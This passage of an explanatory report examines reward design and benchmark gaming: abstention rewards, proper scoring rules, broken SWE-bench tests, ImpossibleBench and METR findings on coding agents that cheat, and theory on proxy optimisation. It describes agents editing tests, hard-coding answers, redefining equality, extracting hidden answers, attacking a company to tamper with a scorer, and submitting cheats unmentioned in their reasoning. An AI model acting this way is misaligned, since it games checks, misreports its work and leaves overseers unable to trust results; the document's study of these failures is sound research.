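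A model that always abstains, like the self-driving car that learns to stay parked, can be hard to train to answer again. Suppose the training method samples ten replies to a question and compares each one's score with the average. If all ten are "I don't know", every score equals the average, so the update is zero and the model doesn't learn to try an answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a collapse in this kind of error-penalised training.

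*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information, and tries to prevent such a collapse by making the reward for refusal depend on the question. In the simplest version, a model earns 0.8 points for refusing a question it has a 20% chance of getting right, and 0.1 for refusing one with a 90% chance. The method also adjusts the reward when the model's refusal rate drifts from the rate appropriate to its estimated abilities.

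*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention cut wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. These studies make it fairly clear that training can teach a model to abstain, though how often it should abstain still depends on the threshold someone chose.

### Rules that reward honest probabilities

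A penalty with one threshold reveals little about a model's confidence. If the threshold is 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer. An examiner who wants the model's probability can ask for it and score it with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting the probability one believes.

The best-known example is the Brier score. A weather forecaster says that the probability of rain is *q*. The outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and the loss is the square of the difference between *q* and the outcome. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, the expected loss is:

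0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)²

The last term is zero only when *q* is 0.7. The forecaster's expected loss is 0.21 if they say 0.7 and 0.30 if they claim to be certain.

It might seem simpler to leave out the squares and use the absolute difference. But then the expected loss is:

0.7 × (1 − *q*) + 0.3 × *q* = 0.7 − 0.4 × *q*

An honest forecaster now expects to lose 0.42, while one who says 1 expects to lose only 0.30. Under this rule, a forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting any belief above 0.5 as 1 and any belief below 0.5 as 0.

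The negative logarithm, the loss from the traffic-light example, is also proper. Language models minimise this loss in pretraining, which is why Kalai and colleagues expect pretrained models to be well calibrated. Good calibration doesn't prevent false statements, however. A model that gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 and then writes one down at random will almost certainly be wrong, even though its probabilities are reasonable.

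Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not train it to report accurate confidence. *CalibraRL* (2026), which studies models that look up documents before they answer, found many wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8. A reward for correctness alone scores these the same as wrong answers given with low confidence, so the paper's method also penalises the gap between confidence and correctness.

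That penalty isn't enough by itself. A model that always gave wrong answers and reported 0% confidence in them would have no gap between its confidence and its accuracy, and its Brier loss would be zero. The reward therefore also needs to give credit for right answers. Suppose it gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier loss in every case. If a model has a probability *p* of being right and reports *p* as its confidence, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². A model does best under this rule by choosing its most probable answer and reporting its true confidence.

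### When the answer key is wrong or missing

Both the penalties and the proper scoring rules assume that the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and a model is 70% sure of its answer, so it should abstain. If the grader accepts one wrong answer in five, the answer's chance of being marked right is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 76%, and the model again scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining.

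Many replies are only partly right. A biography may contain forty true statements and two false ones, and a model can hedge or leave out a doubtful detail instead of refusing to answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, but consider it better than using only right and wrong.

An essay on whether schools should require uniforms has no answer key. A grader could forecast the probability that a human marker will give the essay at least 4 out of 6, and the examiner could apply the Brier score to that forecast once the mark is known. This would reward the grader for honestly predicting the marker's opinion, not the essay's quality.

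## Coding agents scored by software tests

Two correct programs for the same job can look different, so a grader runs a program and checks what it does instead of comparing its code with an answer key. A unit test is a short piece of code that feeds a chosen input to one part of a program and checks the result. The goal is working software, the observable is which tests pass, and a common objective function gives 1 point if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Developers average this score over many tasks to rank coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. They also use the score as a reward when training them.

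### A small function and four tests

Suppose a shop wants a function called `postage` that returns 4 for orders under £50 and 0 for orders of £50 or more. A tester first writes tests for orders of £20 and £80, then adds a test for an order of £50, and finally adds a check for something called `free_limit`. The table shows how three programs do at each stage.

| Program | Correct? | First two tests | With the £50 test | With the `free_limit` check |
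|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free postage from £50 | Yes | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Free postage only above £50 | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| List of the tested orders and their answers | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |

All three programs pass the first two tests. One of them overcharges a customer whose order comes to exactly £50, and another works only for a list of the orders the tester chose. The third test catches the boundary mistake, but it can't catch the program with the list if the programmer can read the test and add £50 to the list.

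The fourth test has the opposite flaw. The tester's solution contains a helper function called `free_limit`, so the tester checks that a function of that name returns 50. That function isn't in the shop's instructions, so the correct program scores 0. The list would score 1 if its author read the test and added a `free_limit` function.

Both errors matter more when the score is used to train an agent. Suppose an agent can solve a harder task honestly in 20% of attempts, but can always pass by listing the answers. Honest attempts earn 0.2 points on average, while listing the answers earns 1. The training update uses only the score, so training will favour listing the answers. Where a test fails correct code, an agent earns more by guessing what the tester had in mind than by following the instructions.

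### Correct programs that fail

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task is a problem that the maintainers of an open-source Python project have since fixed. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix. Its solution is then run against tests it hasn't seen. Some of these fail on the old code and should pass after a proper fix, and the rest check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The solution has to pass them all.

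OpenAI knew by 2024 that some of these tests were unfair. It had engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults survived the review. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers checked each one. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of these tasks.

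In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to write a tool that reads Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working program that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, the maintainers of a mathematics library had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

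OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. An agent that failed only these tasks would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the tasks that the best agent still failed may therefore have been ones that a good programmer would fail too.

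A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it acts, that the Django project had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then probed three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

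The recommendation lasted about five months. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Coding agents then investigated these by running the tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the total). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately and found 249 (34.1%).

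The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark was that the tests were too lenient, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents put the figure at 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews, perhaps because a test that passes a bad program, unlike one that fails a good program, produces no error message to investigate.

The best pass rate, 80.3%, is suspiciously high given how many tasks were faulty. Even if we use the lower count of 27.4% and leave out the lenient tests, about 23% of the tasks had faults that could make a correct solution fail. An agent that failed all of these could score at most 77%, so the top agent must have passed some of them. Some of those passes may have come from lucky guesses about what the tests required. Others may have come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*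 reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after it found models taking solutions from the projects' change histories.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

On an ordinary benchmark, it is hard to tell whether a pass came from good code or from specification gaming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this with tests that contradict the task description. If the description implies that f(2) is 4, one version of the task changes a test to require 5. Another keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one, so f(2) would have to be both 4 and 5. The agent is told to follow the description, so any pass reveals a shortcut.

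They built such tasks from 103 difficult programming problems and 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A language model wrote the altered tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the maintainers' fix or with no change to the code. Unlike in the original benchmark, agents could read and edit the test files. They could submit up to ten times and received feedback after each failure.

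GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test had changed, but only 2.9% of the corresponding programming problems. On the version with two contradictory tests, it passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. The eight models averaged 38%. More capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

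The agents used four kinds of shortcut. Some edited the tests, despite an instruction in capital letters not to. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Some wrote programs that counted how often a function had run, so that the same input could give different answers the first and second time. The fourth shortcut was to change what "equal" meant. In one case, GPT-5 had to make a value equal to two different pieces of text, so it redefined equality for that value to match any text. Editing the tests made up at least 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

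The instructions made a large difference. The table gives the cheating rates of two models when the tests contradicted each other.

| Tasks and instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, no advice about faulty tests | 92% | Over 85% |
| Programming problems, told to stop and explain if a test is wrong | 1% | 33% |
| SWE-bench tasks, told to stop and explain if a test is wrong | 54% | 49% |
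| SWE-bench tasks, with a way to hand the task to a person | 9% | 12% |

In the first three rows, an agent that submitted a failing program received an error report and another turn, so it had to continue even if it had correctly decided to stop. In the last row, the agent could end its run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help, though this worked much less well for Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the cheating evidently happened because the agents had no accepted way to give up.

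Some passes may not be cheating. When only one test has been altered, a programmer might reasonably suspect that the test shows what the client wants and that the description is out of date. That excuse is weaker when two tests contradict each other, and the strict instructions were to stop in either case. Agents may have learned to favor tests over descriptions during training. The SWE-bench audits found that the hidden tests for many real tasks required something the description didn't, so an agent trained on similar tasks would have scored higher by putting the tests first. Zhong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

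Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored their performance. Read-only access helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing tests, and it did not prevent other shortcuts.

A developer could also have a second model look for cheating. Zhong and colleagues tried this with two Claude models, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the programming problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case the second model missed, the task was to stop using an outdated setting, but the altered test required the outdated value. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave that value priority and justified it as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse.

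These models date from 2025. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had hack rates of 37.5% and 20.0% on impossible coding problems under two conditions. Those were the lowest rates of the models compared, but still far from zero. The tasks may differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so we can't use the figures to measure progress since 2025.

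### One model with three scores

A benchmark needs a rule for what to do when an agent cheats, and that rule can greatly change the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can run.

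In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. Hiding tests, which worked well in ImpossibleBench, therefore works only if the agent can't get information about them another way.

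| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose, in an invented example, that a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, passes four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if we leave out the cheated attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. If the success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, the choice of rule changes the horizon a lot.

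None of the rules measures what the model could do if it worked honestly. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, underrates a model that could have solved the task properly but took an available shortcut. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

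METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review.

METR finds some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI doesn't train its models against their chain of thought, a practice that could teach them to hide their intentions there. Its monitoring had also caught other incidents, which it shared with METR. METR argues that the same monitoring would probably catch more dangerous tendencies. If a future model misbehaved far less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This caution is sensible, but it means that a model's cheating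 rate, whether high or low, wouldn't settle whether the model is safe.

Agents can also go well outside a test to get at its scorer. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, their most common reason for joining in was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

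### Whether a learned shortcut spreads

An agent that learns to hard-code the answers to its tests may have learned only that trick. It may also have learned to look for faults in any scoring rule, or to behave badly in situations unrelated to scoring. Testing each possibility requires a different experiment.

Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, trained models on example conversations in which an assistant exploited a simple scoring rule. The tasks were harmless, and many had nothing to do with computers. The trained models also exploited scoring rules on unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones. Some of the models began to misbehave in other ways as well. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broader harmful behaviour that results from narrow training.

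The models in that study learned by imitating finished examples, so the result shows what a model may pick up from examples of gaming. It is weaker evidence about training with a faulty score, because the models didn't discover the shortcuts themselves or receive a reward for them.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* looked more narrowly at whether learning some coding exploits leads a model to use others. The project has 26 kinds of exploit, each with a faulty checker that accepts it, and one secure checker. The simplest exploit is to put a particular phrase in a comment. After training on some of the exploits, the GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar ones significantly more often, whether or not they were asked to hack. The Qwen models did so only when asked. Both families evidently learned something more general than the individual exploits. Qwen seems mainly to have learned how to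 exploit checkers, while GPT-OSS also became more inclined to do it.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025, describes an experiment in which Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from its own training environments. The researchers first made sure the model knew ways to cheat on the tasks, either by describing the cheats in the prompt or by training it beforehand on invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that mentioned them. Models that learned to cheat for reward then misbehaved on unrelated tests.

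Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat this experiment exactly, because the company's models and training environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used four open models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS, and competitive programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. The reward weighted test results four times as heavily as the format of the model's reasoning.

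When the prompt described the loopholes, it also asked the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them under most of the training settings. When knowledge of the loopholes came instead from about 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The models cheated consistently but were not consistently misaligned. Golechha and colleagues used six tests of misaligned behaviour, which they had corrected so that gibberish and misread questions no longer counted as misaligned. The table shows the average over all six tests and the results for the two that drew the most misbehaviour from most models. The prompted runs shown are among those with the worst misbehaviour.

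| Model | Source of knowledge about the loopholes | Average | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
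| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |

In the first row, the test about framing a colleague accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points. Because the average combines several measurements, it would look much the same for a model that misbehaved a little on every test. Olmo 7B's pattern is closer to one serious fault than to a general change in behaviour. Its figures are also hard to compare, because a version trained the same way with the loopholes closed also became slightly more misaligned. The increase for Olmo 32B was clearer.

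Some of the later misbehaviour may come from the documents used to teach the models about the cheats, and not from the reward. Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B were already more misaligned after training on these documents, before any reinforcement learning, although MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect in their model. The runs with loopholes closed help to separate the effect of the documents from that of the reward, as long as the models in those runs were trained on the same documents.

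Golechha and colleagues don't know why their results were weaker than Anthropic's. One possible explanation they offer is a common setting that penalises a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. With a strong penalty, Olmo 32B often wrote out an honest attempt in its chain of thought and then submitted a cheat that it hadn't mentioned. They suspect that a model that cheats this way has memorised a trick without reasoning about it, so the habit has less chance to spread. This kind of cheating would also be harder to catch by monitoring the chain of thought.

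### Preventing the cheating or its effects

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that helped against the wider misalignment. Developers can prevent the cheating, for example by closing loopholes, or give the model more varied safety training afterwards. They can also use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that it may exploit the scoring rule.

The third measure, allowing the cheat in the instructions, is meant to avoid rewarding disobedience. When a model cheats after being told not to, it is rewarded for disobeying as well as for cheating. If the instructions allow the cheat, the same behaviour no longer goes against what the developer asked for, so disobedience is less likely to spread. The model still learns to cheat, however, and its code is no better.

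A model that seems well behaved after such measures may still misbehave in some settings. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. The model could then give good answers to general questions about its values but behave badly on a task that resembles its training. Closing the loopholes avoids this problem because the model never gets a reward for cheating, but the developer has to find them first.

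In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, and says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. It has also added pre-release checks, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted area. As with the tests in ImpossibleBench, an agent that reports success must have broken the rules.

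## When a higher score means the goal is better served

A hypothetical company has 100 units of effort to divide between speed, *x*, and care, *y*. The value of its work is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of speed or care adds less than the one before. The company can measure speed but not care, so its score is *x*. It starts by putting 30 units into speed and 70 into care.

| Speed (the score) | Care | Value |
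|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 70 | 30 | 13.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Between 30 and 50, the score and the value rise together, so anyone who tested the score in that range would trust it. Past 50, every gain in the score lowers the value, and past 70 the company would have been better off changing nothing. Moving from 30 units of speed to 31 adds 0.09 for speed and loses 0.06 for care, while moving from 99 to 100 adds only 0.05 and loses 1.

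### Scores that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world. More of any attribute is better but uses more of a limited supply of resources. A robot receives a score that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world until the score is as high as the resources allow.

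"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose a company's robot is scored on speed but not on care. If any care were left, the robot could give up a little of it, spend the effort on speed and score higher, so the world would not yet have settled.

A second theorem gives conditions under which value eventually falls below any given level. Every sufficiently large change, in any direction, must be either beyond the available resources or bad for the person, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the company's case, care can't fall below zero, so value can't fall below 10. But suppose care could go below zero, as it might if hurried workers began to damage customers' property. Suppose also that each further unit of care lost does twice as much harm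 as the last, and each extra unit of speed brings half as much benefit. The robot would still make the tenth exchange because it raises the score, even though that exchange does 512 times the harm of the first for 1/512 of the benefit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. If the score counts only revenue and engagement, and the website raises them equally, the total climbs to 20 when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

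The most important assumption is that everything the person values competes for the same limited resources. The delivery robot could deliver more parcels if it stopped giving way to pedestrians, because giving way took time. The score also left out the robot's colour, but changing the colour could not increase deliveries. A designer can find the omissions that matter by asking which omitted things use up the agent's time, effort or money.

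### When a crude score still beats doing nothing

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the second theorem doesn't tell us whether a particular score will do harm. In his example, value is happiness plus beauty, and the score counts only happiness. The budget is:

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

Maximising the score leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, for a total value of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 units of each, but a small gain if it started with 2. The theorem's condition holds in both cases. Neth also points out that the condition rules out any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, although maximising a score can do harm even where such a limit exists.

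He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in each of the best feasible states, at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest level. Maximising the score then can't lead to any of those states. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted attribute is above its lowest level today and every feasible state in which it falls to that level is worse than today's. Maximising the score then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would have.

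The company meets both conditions when it starts with 30 units of speed and 70 of care. If it started with 16 of each and left the rest of the budget unspent, its value would be 8. Maximising speed would raise that to 10, so Minimal Balance would hold but Actual Balance would not. Even fully maximising a crude score can therefore be better than leaving resources unused.

Neth also measures the loss. The best possible value is 14.1 and maximising speed gives 10, so the company loses 4.1 by using the score instead of its real goal. It should be willing to give up to that much to measure care properly. Maximising speed also leaves it 3.8 below its first starting point.

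To apply Actual Balance, someone has to judge that a world without care would be worse than the present one. This is often easier than measuring care, since few customers would choose a courier that broke every parcel. But the condition concerns only where the process ends, not when the value will start to fall.

### Changing the score as conditions change

One repair Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable score is a real gain. But a company that has already spent its whole budget can't raise speed without cutting care, so this rule would keep it at 13.8 even though 14.1 is available.

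Another repair is to update the score at each review. The person scores the attributes for which a small change currently adds the most value relative to the resources it uses. At 30 units of speed, one more unit of speed adds more value than one more unit of care, so it makes sense to score speed. Past 50 units of speed, the person should score care instead.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method brings steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Without the assumption about waste, the robot might give up a lot of care for a tiny gain in speed, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately. They also prove that combining the two repairs leads to the best state, provided the score always covers the attributes that matter most and least at that moment and the robot holds the others constant.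 This second proof assumes that value has diminishing returns and that each increase in an attribute takes at least as many resources as the previous increase of the same size.

Neth replies that the person would have to measure every attribute and its effect on value, and someone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. If speed and care are the only attributes, scoring the one that matters most and the one that matters least means scoring both.

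He finds a less demanding strategy more plausible, which is to stop when things get worse and look for a better score. This requires knowing only whether value is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or have some other cause. If the company's customers became less happy during a postal strike, it might wrongly blame its score.

### Scores that never reverse a ranking

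*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a score and a goal "hackable" if there are two policies where one scores higher but serves the goal less well. If no such pair exists, the score is unhackable, though it may still rate two policies as equal when one is better.

The example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table compares the true value of cleaning each room with the points the robot gets for it, in that order.

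| Real worth | Points | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | A higher score never goes with fewer clean rooms |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, which is worth more |

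So a score can leave out a whole room and still be safe, or it can include every room and fail because one weight is too low.

These results assume that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also act at random, the safe score in the first row becomes hackable. Suppose one robot cleans the kitchen every day and nothing else. It scores 0, although its work is worth 1. Another robot rolls a die each morning, cleans the whole house on a six and otherwise does nothing. On average it scores 2/6, and its work is worth 3/6. The second robot scores higher even though the first does more useful work.

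The same construction works in general. Suppose the score and the goal agree on the best and worst policies, and a third policy is worth as much as following the best policy one day in three and the worst on the other days. If the third policy scores only as much as following the best policy one day in four, then a robot that follows the best policy on between a quarter and a third of days, and the worst on the rest, will score higher than the third policy but be worth less. To prevent this for every policy, the score has to rank all policies exactly as the goal does. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only other unhackable score gives every policy the same number. With a different proof, they extend the result to robots whose choices depend only on the current situation.

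Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding potential-based shaping passes this test because neither changes the ranking of policies, but leaving out the kitchen fails it. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those with almost no randomness, doesn't help, because both sets still contain enough slightly different policies for the proof to work.

If the robot must instead choose from a finite list of policies, and at least two of them lead to different behaviour, some unhackable score exists that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the goal does. The designer still has to find that score. In the speed-and-care example, capping speed at 50 units would make the original score safe among policies that spend the whole budget, but the designer would have to know about care to choose that cap.

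Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts any case where a higher score comes with a worse result, however small the difference and however unlikely an agent is to find it. A dishwashing robot's score would be hackable because some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but there is no need to worry that the robot will find that policy in training. They also wrote in 2022 that, in practice, some care had usually been enough to avoid reward hacking. Coding agents have since learned to cheat on their tests, which makes that claim harder to believe.

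### Points for a means to an end

A score can fail badly even when it leaves nothing out. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes an agent that moves between three situations. An ordinary one is worth 0 per step, an intermediate one −1, and the goal a large amount.

For example, suppose a saleswoman waits for enquiries, and the chance of one arriving in any hour is 1 in 100. When one arrives, she spends an hour preparing a quote, which costs the company 1. In the next hour she makes a sale worth 20, then goes back to waiting. A full cycle takes 102 hours on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 an hour.

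Her manager notices that quotes lead to sales, so he gives her 1 point for each hour of preparation instead of deducting 1. If she works normally, she now scores 21 points per cycle, or about 0.21 an hour. If she prepares the first quote forever, she scores 1 point an hour, but the company never makes a sale and loses 1 every hour, the worst average possible.

A sale still earns 20 points, but she has another long wait after each one. Preparation earns far fewer points per hour, but she can do it without a break. If the manager had used potential-based shaping, she would have gained a point when she started the quote, lost it when she finished, and earned nothing extra for the hours in between.

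*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, studies this confusion of means with ends in general. It models the faulty score as a blend of the true reward and the future reward expected from a situation. For the saleswoman, the expected future reward is about 18.6 higher after starting a quote than after waiting, because a sale will follow. A blend of 93% true reward and 7% expected future reward is enough to keep her preparing forever. Van Roy's notes state the paper's theorem that if the share of expected future reward stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the best policy under the blended score is the worst for the goal once the prize is large enough and the wait is long enough.

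People can introduce this fault without writing a reward function. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Researchers asked people to choose between short clips of play and trained a reward function on their choices. The agent trained with it got stuck at the top of the ladder. Van Roy attributes this to people preferring clips in which the player gets closer to the key, which the method treats as a sign that the ladder is valuable in itself. He and Marklund have proposed a model of people's choices that separately counts how promising a clip's last moment is.

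### Whether to limit optimisation

A higher score may serve the goal only up to a point. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate that point in advance for general-purpose AI, so developers cannot rely on stopping before it and must limit how far they optimise these systems.

The argument draws on mathematical work about extreme values. Selecting for a very high score selects partly for the goal and partly for errors in the score. If extreme errors are more common than extremely good results, the highest scores will come mostly from errors once selection is strong enough. Suppose a program writes draft answers, and any quality from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The scorer is perfect, except that a bug gives 100 points to one draft in 1,000, whatever its quality. The table shows the average quality of the highest-scoring draft.

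| Number of drafts | Chance that the bug picks the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 5.0 |

Choosing from 100 drafts works better than choosing from 10, but choosing from 10,000 is no better than picking a draft at random. If the bug mainly affected bad drafts, choosing from 10,000 would be worse than picking at random.

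Maier and colleagues are right that the scores alone don't show the turning point, because the winning score never falls as the number of drafts grows. Somebody who knew how often the bug occurred could calculate the turning point, but a developer usually doesn't know what errors a scorer makes.

A person who reads the winning drafts at each stage could still notice the decline in time. When value falls slowly, noticing late does little harm. If the company stopped at 60 units of speed instead of 50, it would lose only 0.07 in value.

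These checks sometimes fail, though. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an OpenAI model that became sycophantic, or too eager to please, after an update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The model did well on standard benchmarks, and test users preferred it to the old one. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

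The argument is weaker where it claims that harmful over-optimisation is the plausible default. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results about extreme values cover particular families of probability distributions. They reason that large errors are likely because people's preferences are complex and a score can go wrong in many ways. That may be true, but not knowing how often extreme errors occur isn't evidence that they are common.

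Their suggested remedy is to stop training early or restrict the size of the model, but if nobody can locate the turning point, nobody can be sure that a limit falls on the safe side of it. A company that capped speed at 80 would stay within its limit and still end up worse off than it began. If it capped speed at 35, it would miss more than half of the available gain.

When people can undo the harm, taking small steps and checking the goal separately after each one seems better supported than setting a fixed limit. Maier and colleagues worry most about harm that people can't undo, in which a capable system resists correction. A limit set with a wide margin makes more sense there, because a check after the harm would come too late. But that argument also relies on an assumption about how such systems would behave, which the mathematics of scores doesn't supply.

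### Whether training produces an agent that satisfies the rule

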